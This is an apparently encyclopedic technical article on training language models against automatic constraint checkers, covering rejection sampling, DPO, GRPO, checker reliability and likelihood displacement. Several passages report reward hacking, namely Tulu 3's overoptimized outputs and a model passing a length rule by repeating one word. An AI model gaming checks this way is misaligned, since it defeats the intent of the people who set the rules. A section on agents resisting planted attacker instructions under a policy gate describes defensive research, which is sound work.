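# Training language models on automatic rule checks to reduce constraint violations

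## Constraints, automatic checks and the ways to train on them

People who use language models often attach conditions to a task, such as answering in valid JSON (a common data format), staying under a length limit, or never sending money to an account the customer did not name. A simple program can check thousands of outputs against many of these conditions at almost no cost. Training on automatic rule checks uses the results, in place of labels that people would otherwise have to supply, to change the model so that it breaks the rules less often.

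### Request, constraint, rule and checker

Take a shop that sends a model this instruction: describe our kettle, which costs €24.50, in at most 50 words, and name the price. The request is to describe the kettle. The constraint attached to it is the word limit together with the price. Behind that constraint stands something the shop wants, a text short enough for its page from which a customer learns the price. This is the intended constraint: what the person who wrote the rule wants the output to respect. The rule encodes it in terms that a program can test, and the checker is the program that applies one or more rules to an output and returns pass or fail. For the kettle, the checker could run like this:

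1. Split the output at every space and line break, and count the pieces.
2. If there are more than 50 pieces, return fail.
3. Search the output for the characters "€24.50". If they are missing, return fail.
4. Otherwise return pass.

A violation is an output that fails the checker's rule, which can differ from the intended constraint. For example, a text that gives the price as "24 euros 50" is clear to the customer but fails step 3. None of the four steps tests whether the text describes a kettle, so a text about another product could pass.

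*Aligning to Constraints for Data-Efficient Language Model Customization* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) sorts constraints by how much text a checker must read. A word limit can be checked from the output alone. The price rule also requires the request, because the checker must know which price to look for. Some constraints span several requests. For example, the answers to "what happened before event A?" and "what happened after event A?" should not overlap, and a checker can establish that only by comparing them. When a model uses software tools, a checker can also judge a single action. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a gate, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and refuses those that a written policy forbids.

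### The model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Researchers who view the model in training this way call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training shifts probability from some outputs to others. Many methods also keep a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference policy, and measure the shift against it.

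The simplest form of training is supervised fine-tuning, which takes example outputs and raises the probability of each token in them. The examples may come from people, another model or the policy itself. Because the policy is a distribution, sampling it several times on one prompt can produce some texts that pass and others that fail. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, sampled two models up to 64 times per prompt on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints code can check. The share of prompts with at least one passing output among the 64 was over 20% higher than the share that passed on a single try. The models could therefore already produce many passing outputs, but with too low a probability.

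### Four uses of one verdict

Suppose the policy writes four kettle descriptions.

| Output | Words | Names €24.50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | yes | pass |
| B | 63 | yes | fail |
| C | 41 | no | fail |
| D | 71 | no | fail |

A developer can keep only A and fine-tune on it. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the outputs come from the policy, but the same filter works on outputs from any source. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, had a different model, QwQ-32B, answer prompts with constraints and kept only the answers that passed every constraint's checker. Filtering uses only the outputs that pass, so the model learns nothing from B, C and D.

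Preference pairs make use of failing outputs by matching each with a passing output for the same prompt, so the table yields three pairs: A with B, A with C and A with D. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to raise the probability of the passing output relative to the failing one. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from about 48,000 prompts, which combined 23 code-checkable constraints. They scored each output by the share of its constraints it met and paired high-scoring outputs with low-scoring ones, so the preferred output did not have to meet every constraint.

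Yu compared filtering with pairing, using the same verdicts for both, on Qwen3-8B acting as an agent in tasks where an attacker had planted instructions. Before training, 37.2% of the model's runs on held-out tasks contained a forbidden call. Fine-tuning on runs that both completed the task and passed the gate reduced this to 28.8%. Fine-tuning on all completed runs did almost as well, at 30.8%, because most completed runs passed the gate anyway. A further round of DPO, with runs that broke the policy as the rejected examples, reduced the rate from 28.8% to 10.3%, so most of the improvement in this setting came from the round that used failures.

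A pair needs at least one passing output, however. If the policy passes the kettle checker one time in ten, all four samples for a prompt will fail about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and no pair forms. The developer then has only unpaired negatives, which are failing outputs with no passing output for the same prompt. The developer can still train on these with either of two losses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, and negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of undesirable ones.

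All three of these uses can run on a stored batch of outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead samples fresh outputs from the policy as it changes, and pays the checker's verdict as a reward. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on training open models. The policy there maximizes the average, over its own outputs, of

v(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

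where v is 10 if output y passes the check for prompt x and 0 if it does not. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that distance counts against the reward.

### GRPO, worked on four outputs

A training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the probabilities of the model's outputs. The Tulu 3 team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 DeepSeekMath work, has no critic. It compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt, as explained in *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. By late 2025, GRPO was the de facto standard for RLVR, according to *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025).

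For each output i in the group, GRPO computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the output's reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and k passes among G outputs, σ equals √(k(G − k)) / G. The kettle group has one pass in four, so μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Output A gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and B, C and D each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in A and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, including the words in B that state the price correctly. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token's probability, and the original method adds a KL term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

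If all four outputs pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove more generally that with pass/fail rewards the update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the passing outputs and the average direction that favours the failing ones. σ is largest, at 0.5, when half the outputs pass. At a pass rate p, the probability that all G outputs in a group pass or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For the shop's one-in-ten policy, that is 66% with four samples and 19% with sixteen, the number Peng and colleagues drew. So when the model almost never satisfies a rule, each useful update takes many samples.

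Two common variants change how the algorithm handles σ. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so the kettle outputs would get advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. This is meant to keep very hard and very easy prompts, where σ is small, from getting extra weight. DAPO discards the unanimous groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. The Olmo 3 developers adopted both changes and also dropped the KL term, which they report did not destabilize training.

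Developers also choose how to score an output that meets some constraints and breaks others. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) the reward is the fraction satisfied, and *VISA* (2026) uses the same formula for instructions about images. On the kettle group this changes a good deal:

| Output | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Fractional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.41 |
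| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

The fractional reward separates D, which breaks both rules, from B and C, which break one each. It also gives a signal in many groups where no output passes every check. The Instella-MoE developers attribute this practice to Olmo 3 as well, but the Olmo 3 report describes giving a reward of 1 only when an output satisfies every constraint.

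### Why train when a filter would do

Without training the model, the shop could resample until a text passes or use constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, the tokens that would break the rule. Resampling takes time. In *BriConstrain* (2026), on models that design brick assemblies, allowing two, four or eight attempts multiplied the time per output token by 1.65, 2.01 and 2.14. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, add that resampling becomes impractical when almost nothing passes. They argue that blocking tokens distorts the model's distribution and may not produce a complete valid output within the token budget. For the kettle, a blocking rule could leave the model free for 49 words and then allow only the price. Researchers disagree about how much harm blocking does. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026),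 in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and found that, with the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding. They trace most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts. For a pure format rule, constrained decoding may well be enough.

The argument for training is stronger where a block interrupts work in progress. Yu's gate adds latency to every tool call. It also lowered the share of tasks the untrained agent completed under attack from 35.5% to 32.2%, and from 33.3% to 19.0% on travel bookings. Because the gate doesn't change the model, the agent kept attempting forbidden calls. Training on the gate's verdicts reduced the share of runs in which the gate intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%, though Yu gives this figure for only one training run. Yu kept the gate after training because a trained model still sometimes breaks the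 policy.

### From ACT and Tulu 3 to current practice

Wang and colleagues designed their method, ACT (Aligning to ConsTraints), for companies that want to adapt a model to a task but have no annotators. ACT samples several outputs for each unlabelled prompt, ranks them by how well they satisfy the task's constraints, and trains the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model sorted names in sentences into 112 types, with a short Python function as the checker. Training on 1,000 unlabelled examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on human labels for the same examples. In another test, on news summarization, the checker was a learned score of similarity between summary and article. Overlap with human-written summaries (ROUGE-L) rose from 13.6 to 15.7 with no human summaries in training, and to 18.2 when a tenth of the examples had them, which matched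 fine-tuning on human summaries for every example. The researchers also enforced the constraint at inference in all these comparisons, so the gains are in addition to what enforcement alone achieves.

The Tulu 3 team brought constraint checks into reinforcement learning for a general-purpose model. Half of their 29,946 RLVR prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were ordinary instructions with checkable constraints added. Instruction following improved only slightly, with IFEval scores rising from 81.1 to 82.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6 to 83.2 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Some 8B runs reached 84.8 but did worse on other benchmarks. Runs that moved far from the reference policy produced what the team called overoptimized outputs, an early case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended result gets worse.

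Later work achieved much larger gains with the same idea. Peng and colleagues, who judged the Tulu 3 improvement limited, started from that project's supervised fine-tuned model and trained it with GRPO on about 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. Code checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged constraints such as style. The strict IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, compared with 79.7 for the finished Tulu 3 model. Because the starting point, data and algorithm all differed from Tulu 3's, it is hard to say which change mattered most. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model scored 77.9 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same type, it scored 30.0, 28.3 and 41.6 at the same stages. The Olmo 3 DPO pairs set a strong model's answers against a weak model's without using a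 checker, so the drop after DPO is not evidence against building pairs from a checker's verdicts.

In 2026 developers have given constraint checks their own training stage and have extended training to constraints that code cannot test. The Instella-MoE model spent 1,400 steps training on constraint checks before its other reinforcement learning. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for constraints that code cannot test and verifiable rewards for the rest, while *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has language models grade outputs against generated checklists. The checklists brought large gains, but a rule-based checker, run for comparison, still gave the highest IFEval score, 88.92. Checkers are now used to evaluate models as well as to reward them. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates instruction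 following solely by the share of IFBench constraints that a model's outputs satisfy.

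## What a passed or failed check proves

If the shop really needs a kettle description of at most 50 words, one of 63 words is wrong, however good it is otherwise. One of 46 words meets the limit but may still be wrong, for example because it describes a toaster. The word limit is a necessary condition for an acceptable text but not a sufficient one, because meeting it doesn't guarantee that the text is acceptable. When a checker tests a necessary condition, a fail proves that the output is wrong, but a pass shows only that the checker found none of the faults it tests for.

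A pass does not prove that an output is acceptable. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, notes that a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel could meet the length rule by writing "resumo" (summary) 80 times. This would be a false pass, which is a pass for an output that breaks the intended constraint or fails the task. A false fail is a fail for an acceptable output.

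For some checkers, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. A maths checker compares the model's final answer with a stored one. A match almost guarantees that the answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the model wrote 0.5 where the key has 1/2. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based maths checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the maths answers such checkers accept are right. On general-science questions, the checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Length limits, required formats and forbidden actions are closer to necessary conditions, so for them a fail is usually the stronger evidence.

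### When a fail is wrong

A failed check proves a violation only if the rule is necessary, the code implements the rule, and the checker reads the output correctly. The kettle's price rule is not necessary, as the "24 euros 50" text showed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the same fault in a benchmark where models repair bugs in Python projects. Unit tests, small programs that run the repaired code, check each repair. For one bug, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the task description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

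OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of these, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description had not requested. The rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower, because models keep failing problems with faulty tests, which made those problems more likely to be reviewed. For the same reason, a developer who collects failures for training will tend to collect faulty rules too.

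Rules can also contradict each other. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to avoid commas. Every output fails this prompt, so a failed check cannot separate better outputs from worse ones.

The same work found checking code that did not match its rule. IFEval's letter counter handled only a to z, although some prompts set requirements for other symbols. The kettle checker has a similar fault. It counts a dash with a space on each side as a word, which can push a 50-word text over the limit.

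Running a known good answer through the checker exposes many such errors. After an update to the latest IFBench code, the reference answers for three tasks in *ComplexIF* (2026) failed their own checkers. Even a single pass can show that a rule is very hard, not that its checker is broken. Twelve models failed all 369 attempts at a story whose 26 sentences had to begin with the letters A to Z in order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 4 of 31 tasks.

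A check can fail a correct answer because it misreads the output. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct maths answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was a false fail. In its default setting, the math-verify library rejected about 20% of the rewrites it is meant to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of these rejections. For example, the library accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces and punctuation, so the false-fail rate on real outputs would probably be lower.

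For instructions, the same problem arises in deciding what counts as part of the answer. *CAPITU* scores each output strictly, exactly as written, and also loosely, where an instruction counts as met if it holds after removing the first line, the last line or the formatting marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 met every instruction on 73.5% of prompts by the strict score and 84.0% by the loose one. The right score depends on the use. If the shop's page shows the whole output, for example, an added heading takes up space and should count as part of the answer.

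Small errors add up when a checker applies many rules. If each of ten rules independently rejects 1% of good outputs, the whole checker rejects 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

### Measuring how one-sided a checker is

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the result of a check and r* for whether the output is truly correct. A pass is r = 1 and a fail is r = 0. A correct output has r* = 1 and an incorrect one has r* = 0.

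- The share of fails that are truly wrong is P(r* = 0 | r = 0).
- The share of passes that are nevertheless wrong is P(r* = 0 | r = 1).
- The share of wrong outputs that the checker flags is P(r = 0 | r* = 0).

A checker is called one-sided when the outputs it fails are usually wrong, but the outputs it passes are also wrong too often to ignore. A training method proposed for such checkers learns only from the failed outputs.

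The researchers measured these quantities on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning. On three programming benchmarks, the checker ran only the public unit tests that come with each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full suite, which adds hidden tests. CodeContests problems have an average of 1.9 public tests and 12 tests in the full suite. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which features belong to which house. For these puzzles, the checker tested only whether the answer had the right format and used permitted values, not whether it satisfied the clues. On OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, the model checked its own solutions for errors.

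| Benchmark | Checker | Fails truly wrong (%) | Passes nevertheless wrong (%) | Wrong outputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | public unit tests | 100 / 100 | 20.7 / 19.7 | 91.3 / 91.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | public unit tests | 100 / 100 | 24.0 / 25.9 | 89.2 / 88.0 |
| TACO | public unit tests | 100 / 100 | 64.5 / 66.8 | 87.9 / 82.5 |
| ZebraLogic | format and permitted values | 100 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 34.8 / 56.2 |
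| OlympiadBench | the model itself | 95.8 / 97.4 | 46.3 / 44.4 | 12.5 / 8.8 |

In each cell the first figure is for the 4B model and the second for the 8B model.

The 100% figures for the unit tests and the puzzle checks follow from the set-up. The full test suite includes the public tests, so a program that fails a public test counts as wrong. The correct solution to a puzzle always has the right format and permitted values, so an answer that lacks either is also wrong. If a public test were faulty in the way OpenAI describes, the full suite would contain the same fault and the figure would still be 100%.

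Hidden tests can be faulty too. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, which found that only about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed extended ones were really wrong. If the hidden tests in these benchmarks have similar faults, the table overstates how many passes are wrong.

When a model checks its own work, a fail can be wrong, so 95.8% and 97.4% are real measurements. The prompt helps explain these figures because it told the model to report an error only if it could name a specific one that changed the answer, and to accept the solution when in doubt. This caution kept false fails rare, but the model missed about nine in ten wrong solutions.

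A program's fails can also be unreliable when the rule is hard to express in code. Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *SBCO*, had language models write a program to check each constraint on travel plans and shopping carts, then compared the results with those of the benchmark's own grader. Every fail for exceeding the travel budget was correct, but on the hardest shopping tasks, only 14% of the fails for an unwanted extra product were correct. A check for reasonable transfer times never wrongly failed a plan, but it found only 17% of the violations.

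### One thousand outputs

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, and 400 are wrong. The checker catches 35% of the wrong outputs, about the share the puzzle checks caught with the 4B model, and rejects no correct ones.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Good | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

All 140 rejections are correct, but 260 of the 860 passes are wrong. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an output is wrong only from 40% to about 30%. In a preference pair built from these outputs, the rejected text would always be wrong, and the preferred text would also be wrong about 30% of the time.

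The 30% depends on the policy as much as on the checker. If a share w of the outputs is wrong and the checker flags a share c of those, with no false fails, then the share of passes that are wrong is

w(1 − c) / (1 − wc)

If 800 outputs were wrong instead of 400, the same checker would pass 720 texts, of which 520 (72%) would be wrong. This effect of the share of wrong outputs explains a difference in the measurements by Xu and colleagues. With the 4B model, the public tests caught similar shares of the wrong programs on TACO (87.9%) and CodeContests (91.3%), yet 64.5% of the passing programs were wrong on TACO and only 20.7% on CodeContests. Solving the formula for w shows that about 94% of the model's TACO programs were wrong, compared with 75% on CodeContests. A developer who measures how reliable passes are for one model therefore cannot assume the same figure for another.

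A failed check is less reliable when the policy is good and the checker rejects some good outputs. Suppose the checker rejects 35% of wrong outputs and 5% of good ones. If 400 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it makes 140 correct rejections and 30 false ones, so 82% of the rejected outputs are wrong. If the policy improves until only 100 outputs are wrong, the checker makes 35 correct rejections and 45 false ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

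### Thresholds, taste and abstention

Whether a 51-word kettle text is a real failure depends on why the shop set the limit at 50. If its website cuts off everything after the fiftieth word, the fail is correct. If the shop only wants the text to fit the page, the limit is a proxy for space, and 51 short words may take less room than 50 long ones. The check still fails a 51-word text that might fit, just as it fails a 90-word text that almost certainly won't.

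Near misses like this are common. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. With the plainest wording, eleven models complied 49.5% of the time, and the average error across all answers, including correct ones, was 0.71 words. The failing answers were therefore off by only about 1.4 words on average. Where a 50-word limit is only a stand-in, a developer could fail texts above 60 words and give no verdict on those between 51 and 60. The checker would miss more wrong texts, but its fails would be more trustworthy.

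Rules of taste are harder to defend as necessary conditions. *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a melody can be parsed and whether its words match the lyrics, which any usable output must satisfy. It also limits the share of neighbouring notes with the same pitch, sets minimum and maximum note lengths, and requires every pitch to lie in a fixed range, for example from middle C to two octaves above it. Antônio Carlos Jobim's "One Note Samba", which opens with a long run on a single pitch, could break the repetition rule, and a melody for a baritone could break the range rule. Failing a rule of taste is evidence, but not proof, that a melody is dull or hard to sing. Running these rules on melodies that people wrote and sang would show how often the rules reject good music.

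A checker can also abstain, returning neither pass nor fail. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, allow this in rules that judge whether a model was right to refuse a request. A language model first records ten attributes, such as the topic, whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules then turn the attributes into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". The checker abstains if no rule applies.

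Of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, 476 have no applicable rule. Of these, 384 involve topics outside the listed categories. The other 92 involve requests on a sensitive topic, such as drugs, that neither ask for a method nor mention a purpose such as study or fiction. Abstention removed only 5 of 481 candidate pairs, but Lyu and Rahmani had taken those pairs from a set that an earlier version of the labelling could already decide, so abstention may well be more common on new data.

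Counting an abstention or a crash as a fail would mix outputs of unknown quality with proven failures. One maths checker that Xin tested crashed on 12.7% of the correct answers, returning no verdict, and judged all the others correctly. If training gave a crash the same reward as a fail, each of those crashes would become a false fail. Kulkarni and colleagues abstain on whole constraints by leaving out any checking program that finds less than 55% of violations or is right in less than 80% of its fails.

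Missing verdicts may also cluster in one kind of case. When Lyu and Rahmani tested attribute recording on 200 prompts, it failed on eight, all among the 22 that were about self-harm and marked "harmful". The language model had refused or offered support instead of listing the attributes.

Abstaining does not prevent errors when a rule applies to a misread input. On 43 of 182 prompts, the language model recorded a request for step-by-step instructions where most human raters saw none. On a sensitive topic, that mistake can cause a helpful answer to a harmless question to be labeled "harmful compliance". A logic solver confirmed that the eight rules never give conflicting verdicts, and anyone can recompute each label from the stored attributes, but recomputing a label won't reveal that an attribute is wrong.

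## Learning from a passing and a failing answer to the same prompt

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that passes and one that fails, such as kettle texts A and B. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived its loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the objective that RLVR also uses, where β sets the weight of the KL penalty. DPO needs no separate network to predict rewards.

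### From a reward to a loss on pairs

For any reward R(x, y), the policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Suppose the shop's policy passes one time in ten, and a pass earns 1 and a fail 0. With β = 1, each passing text gains a factor of e (about 2.7) over each failing one, and the pass rate rises only to 23%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and almost every output passes.

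Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible text. DPO removes it by comparing two outputs:

1. Solve the equation for the reward: R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which output y₊ beats output y₋ with probability σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋)). Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability.
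3. Insert the first formula into the second. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel.
4. Replace π* with π_θ, the policy in training, and minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the passing output wins.

The result is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π_θ(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π_θ(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))]

Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much training has raised or lowered an output's probability. The quantity m is the margin.

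The Bradley-Terry model suits human judges, who sometimes disagree, better than a checker, which always ranks a pass above a fail. Because σ(m) reaches 1 only when the margin m is infinite, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) cites earlier work showing that DPO overfits when one answer is always preferred: the implied reward tends to infinity and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Stopping training early limits this overfitting, and many developers train on each pair only once.

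### One margin, two outcomes

The gradient of the loss describes a single training step:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y₋ | x)]

A step against this gradient raises the passing output's log-probability and lowers the failing output's, both with weight β · σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 for pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy has not yet separated. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

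With β = 0.1, two very different policies can have the same loss:

| | Log-ratio, passing | Log-ratio, failing | Margin | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Policy 1 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Policy 2 | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Under policy 1, the passing text is 7.4 times as likely as before training and the failing text about a twentieth as likely. Under policy 2, both are less likely than before training, the passing text by a factor of 148 and the failing text by a factor of 22,000. The loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, which is 5 in each case.

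### When the passing output becomes less likely

Policy 2 is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the preferred outputs lose probability. It happens because the two outputs share the model's parameters, so lowering the probability of one text can also lower that of a similar text. The lost probability has to go to other outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. The shop loses nothing if the probability of kettle text A moves to other short descriptions with the price, but it is worse off if the probability moves to descriptions of a toaster.

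Razin and colleagues produced a catastrophic case with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose. In their explanation, the update raises the probability of words whose internal vectors point along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words have in common cancels in that difference, so what remains may have little to do with saying no.

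In a larger experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after training. Pairs from a pass/fail checker avoid the most obvious form of this problem because the two outputs always have different verdicts. But the outputs can still be almost identical, for example when one has 50 words and the other has 51.

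Displacement also occurs with ordinary preference data. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on human preferences. The log-probability of preferred outputs fell by 11.90 on average and that of rejected outputs by 26.35, while the model's single most likely continuations gained probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run of 1,000 passes over 100 pairs in which the average log-probability of the preferred outputs fell from −247 to −308.

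Longer training seems to make the harm worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes. As judge, GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

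### Remedies for displacement

A common remedy adds a supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y₊ | x), to the loss. For policy 2, DPO alone pushes each output with a weight of 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. With λ = 0.3 and the added term summed over all tokens, the upward push on the passing output becomes 0.338, and the downward push on the failing one stays at 0.038. If the code instead averages the term over a text of 60 tokens, it adds only 0.005, so the same λ can have very different effects in two studies. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best chat scores at 0.03. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used 0.5 and still reports lost ability on some tasks.

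In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop, but removing similar pairs raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose outputs were least similar in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing a text. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict displacement, so comparing words alone is a poor way to find risky pairs. The rejected output was often the longer one in pairs with high similarity scores. A maximum-length rule produces many pairs with a longer rejected output, so a developer who uses one has particular reason to watch for displacement.

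Other remedies change how the loss treats the rejected output. *DPO-Shift* (2025) scales down its log-ratio in every pair. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, scales it down only when the rejected output has already become unlikely. Two older methods, IPO and Cal-DPO, discourage the margin or the implied rewards from growing without limit. Mouiche and Bahi compared them all on Pythia-410M:

| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred outputs | Change in unrelated outputs |
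|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

All figures are changes in log-probability, and the margin here omits β. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but IPO lowered the probability of the preferred outputs, while Gate-DPO raised it. DPO-Shift barely helped in this test, although its developers report that it raises the probability of preferred outputs.

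Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of an output's current probability to its original one. If β is 0.1, the passing output's probability is unchanged and the failing output's log-ratio is −3, the margin is 6, compared with 0.3 under DPO, so training soon stops pushing the two probabilities apart. After four passes over the training data, SquaredPO's summaries still won 51.0% of comparisons with the original model's. After one pass it did no better than DPO, so a developer who trains only briefly may not need it.

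A developer with a checker can test progress directly by sampling new outputs during training and counting how many pass. A falling probability for text A matters little if more of the new outputs satisfy the rule and describe the kettle well.

### What the model learns from a pair

DPO uses only the two texts in a pair, not the rule the checker used to separate them. Kettle texts A and B both name the price, but B, the failing text, is 17 words longer. If B is also friendlier or more informative, training lowers the probability of those qualities too. Over thousands of pairs, this effect roughly cancels out for qualities that are equally common in passing and failing texts, but not for those more common in failing texts. Under a word limit, failing texts will usually contain more detail, so the model may learn to leave out detail even when there is room for it.

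Passing and failing answers can also differ in style because they come from different models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, collected outputs from five models for prompts with up to five constraints. Qwen-72B met every constraint in 26% of its outputs and Llama3-8b in 6%. If each model supplied the same number of outputs and the pairs drew on them evenly, Qwen-72B would account for a third of the passing answers but only 18% of the failing ones. The policy would then also learn to write more like Qwen-72B. Sampling both answers from the policy avoids this.

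Monitoring what the checker does not measure can help keep a model from learning to write too little. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) built pairs of patient summaries using a verifier that judged whether the evidence supported each claim. A model could improve its score by claiming less, so the paper considered only versions whose summaries were at least 95% as long as the original model's and contained at most half a claim fewer on average.

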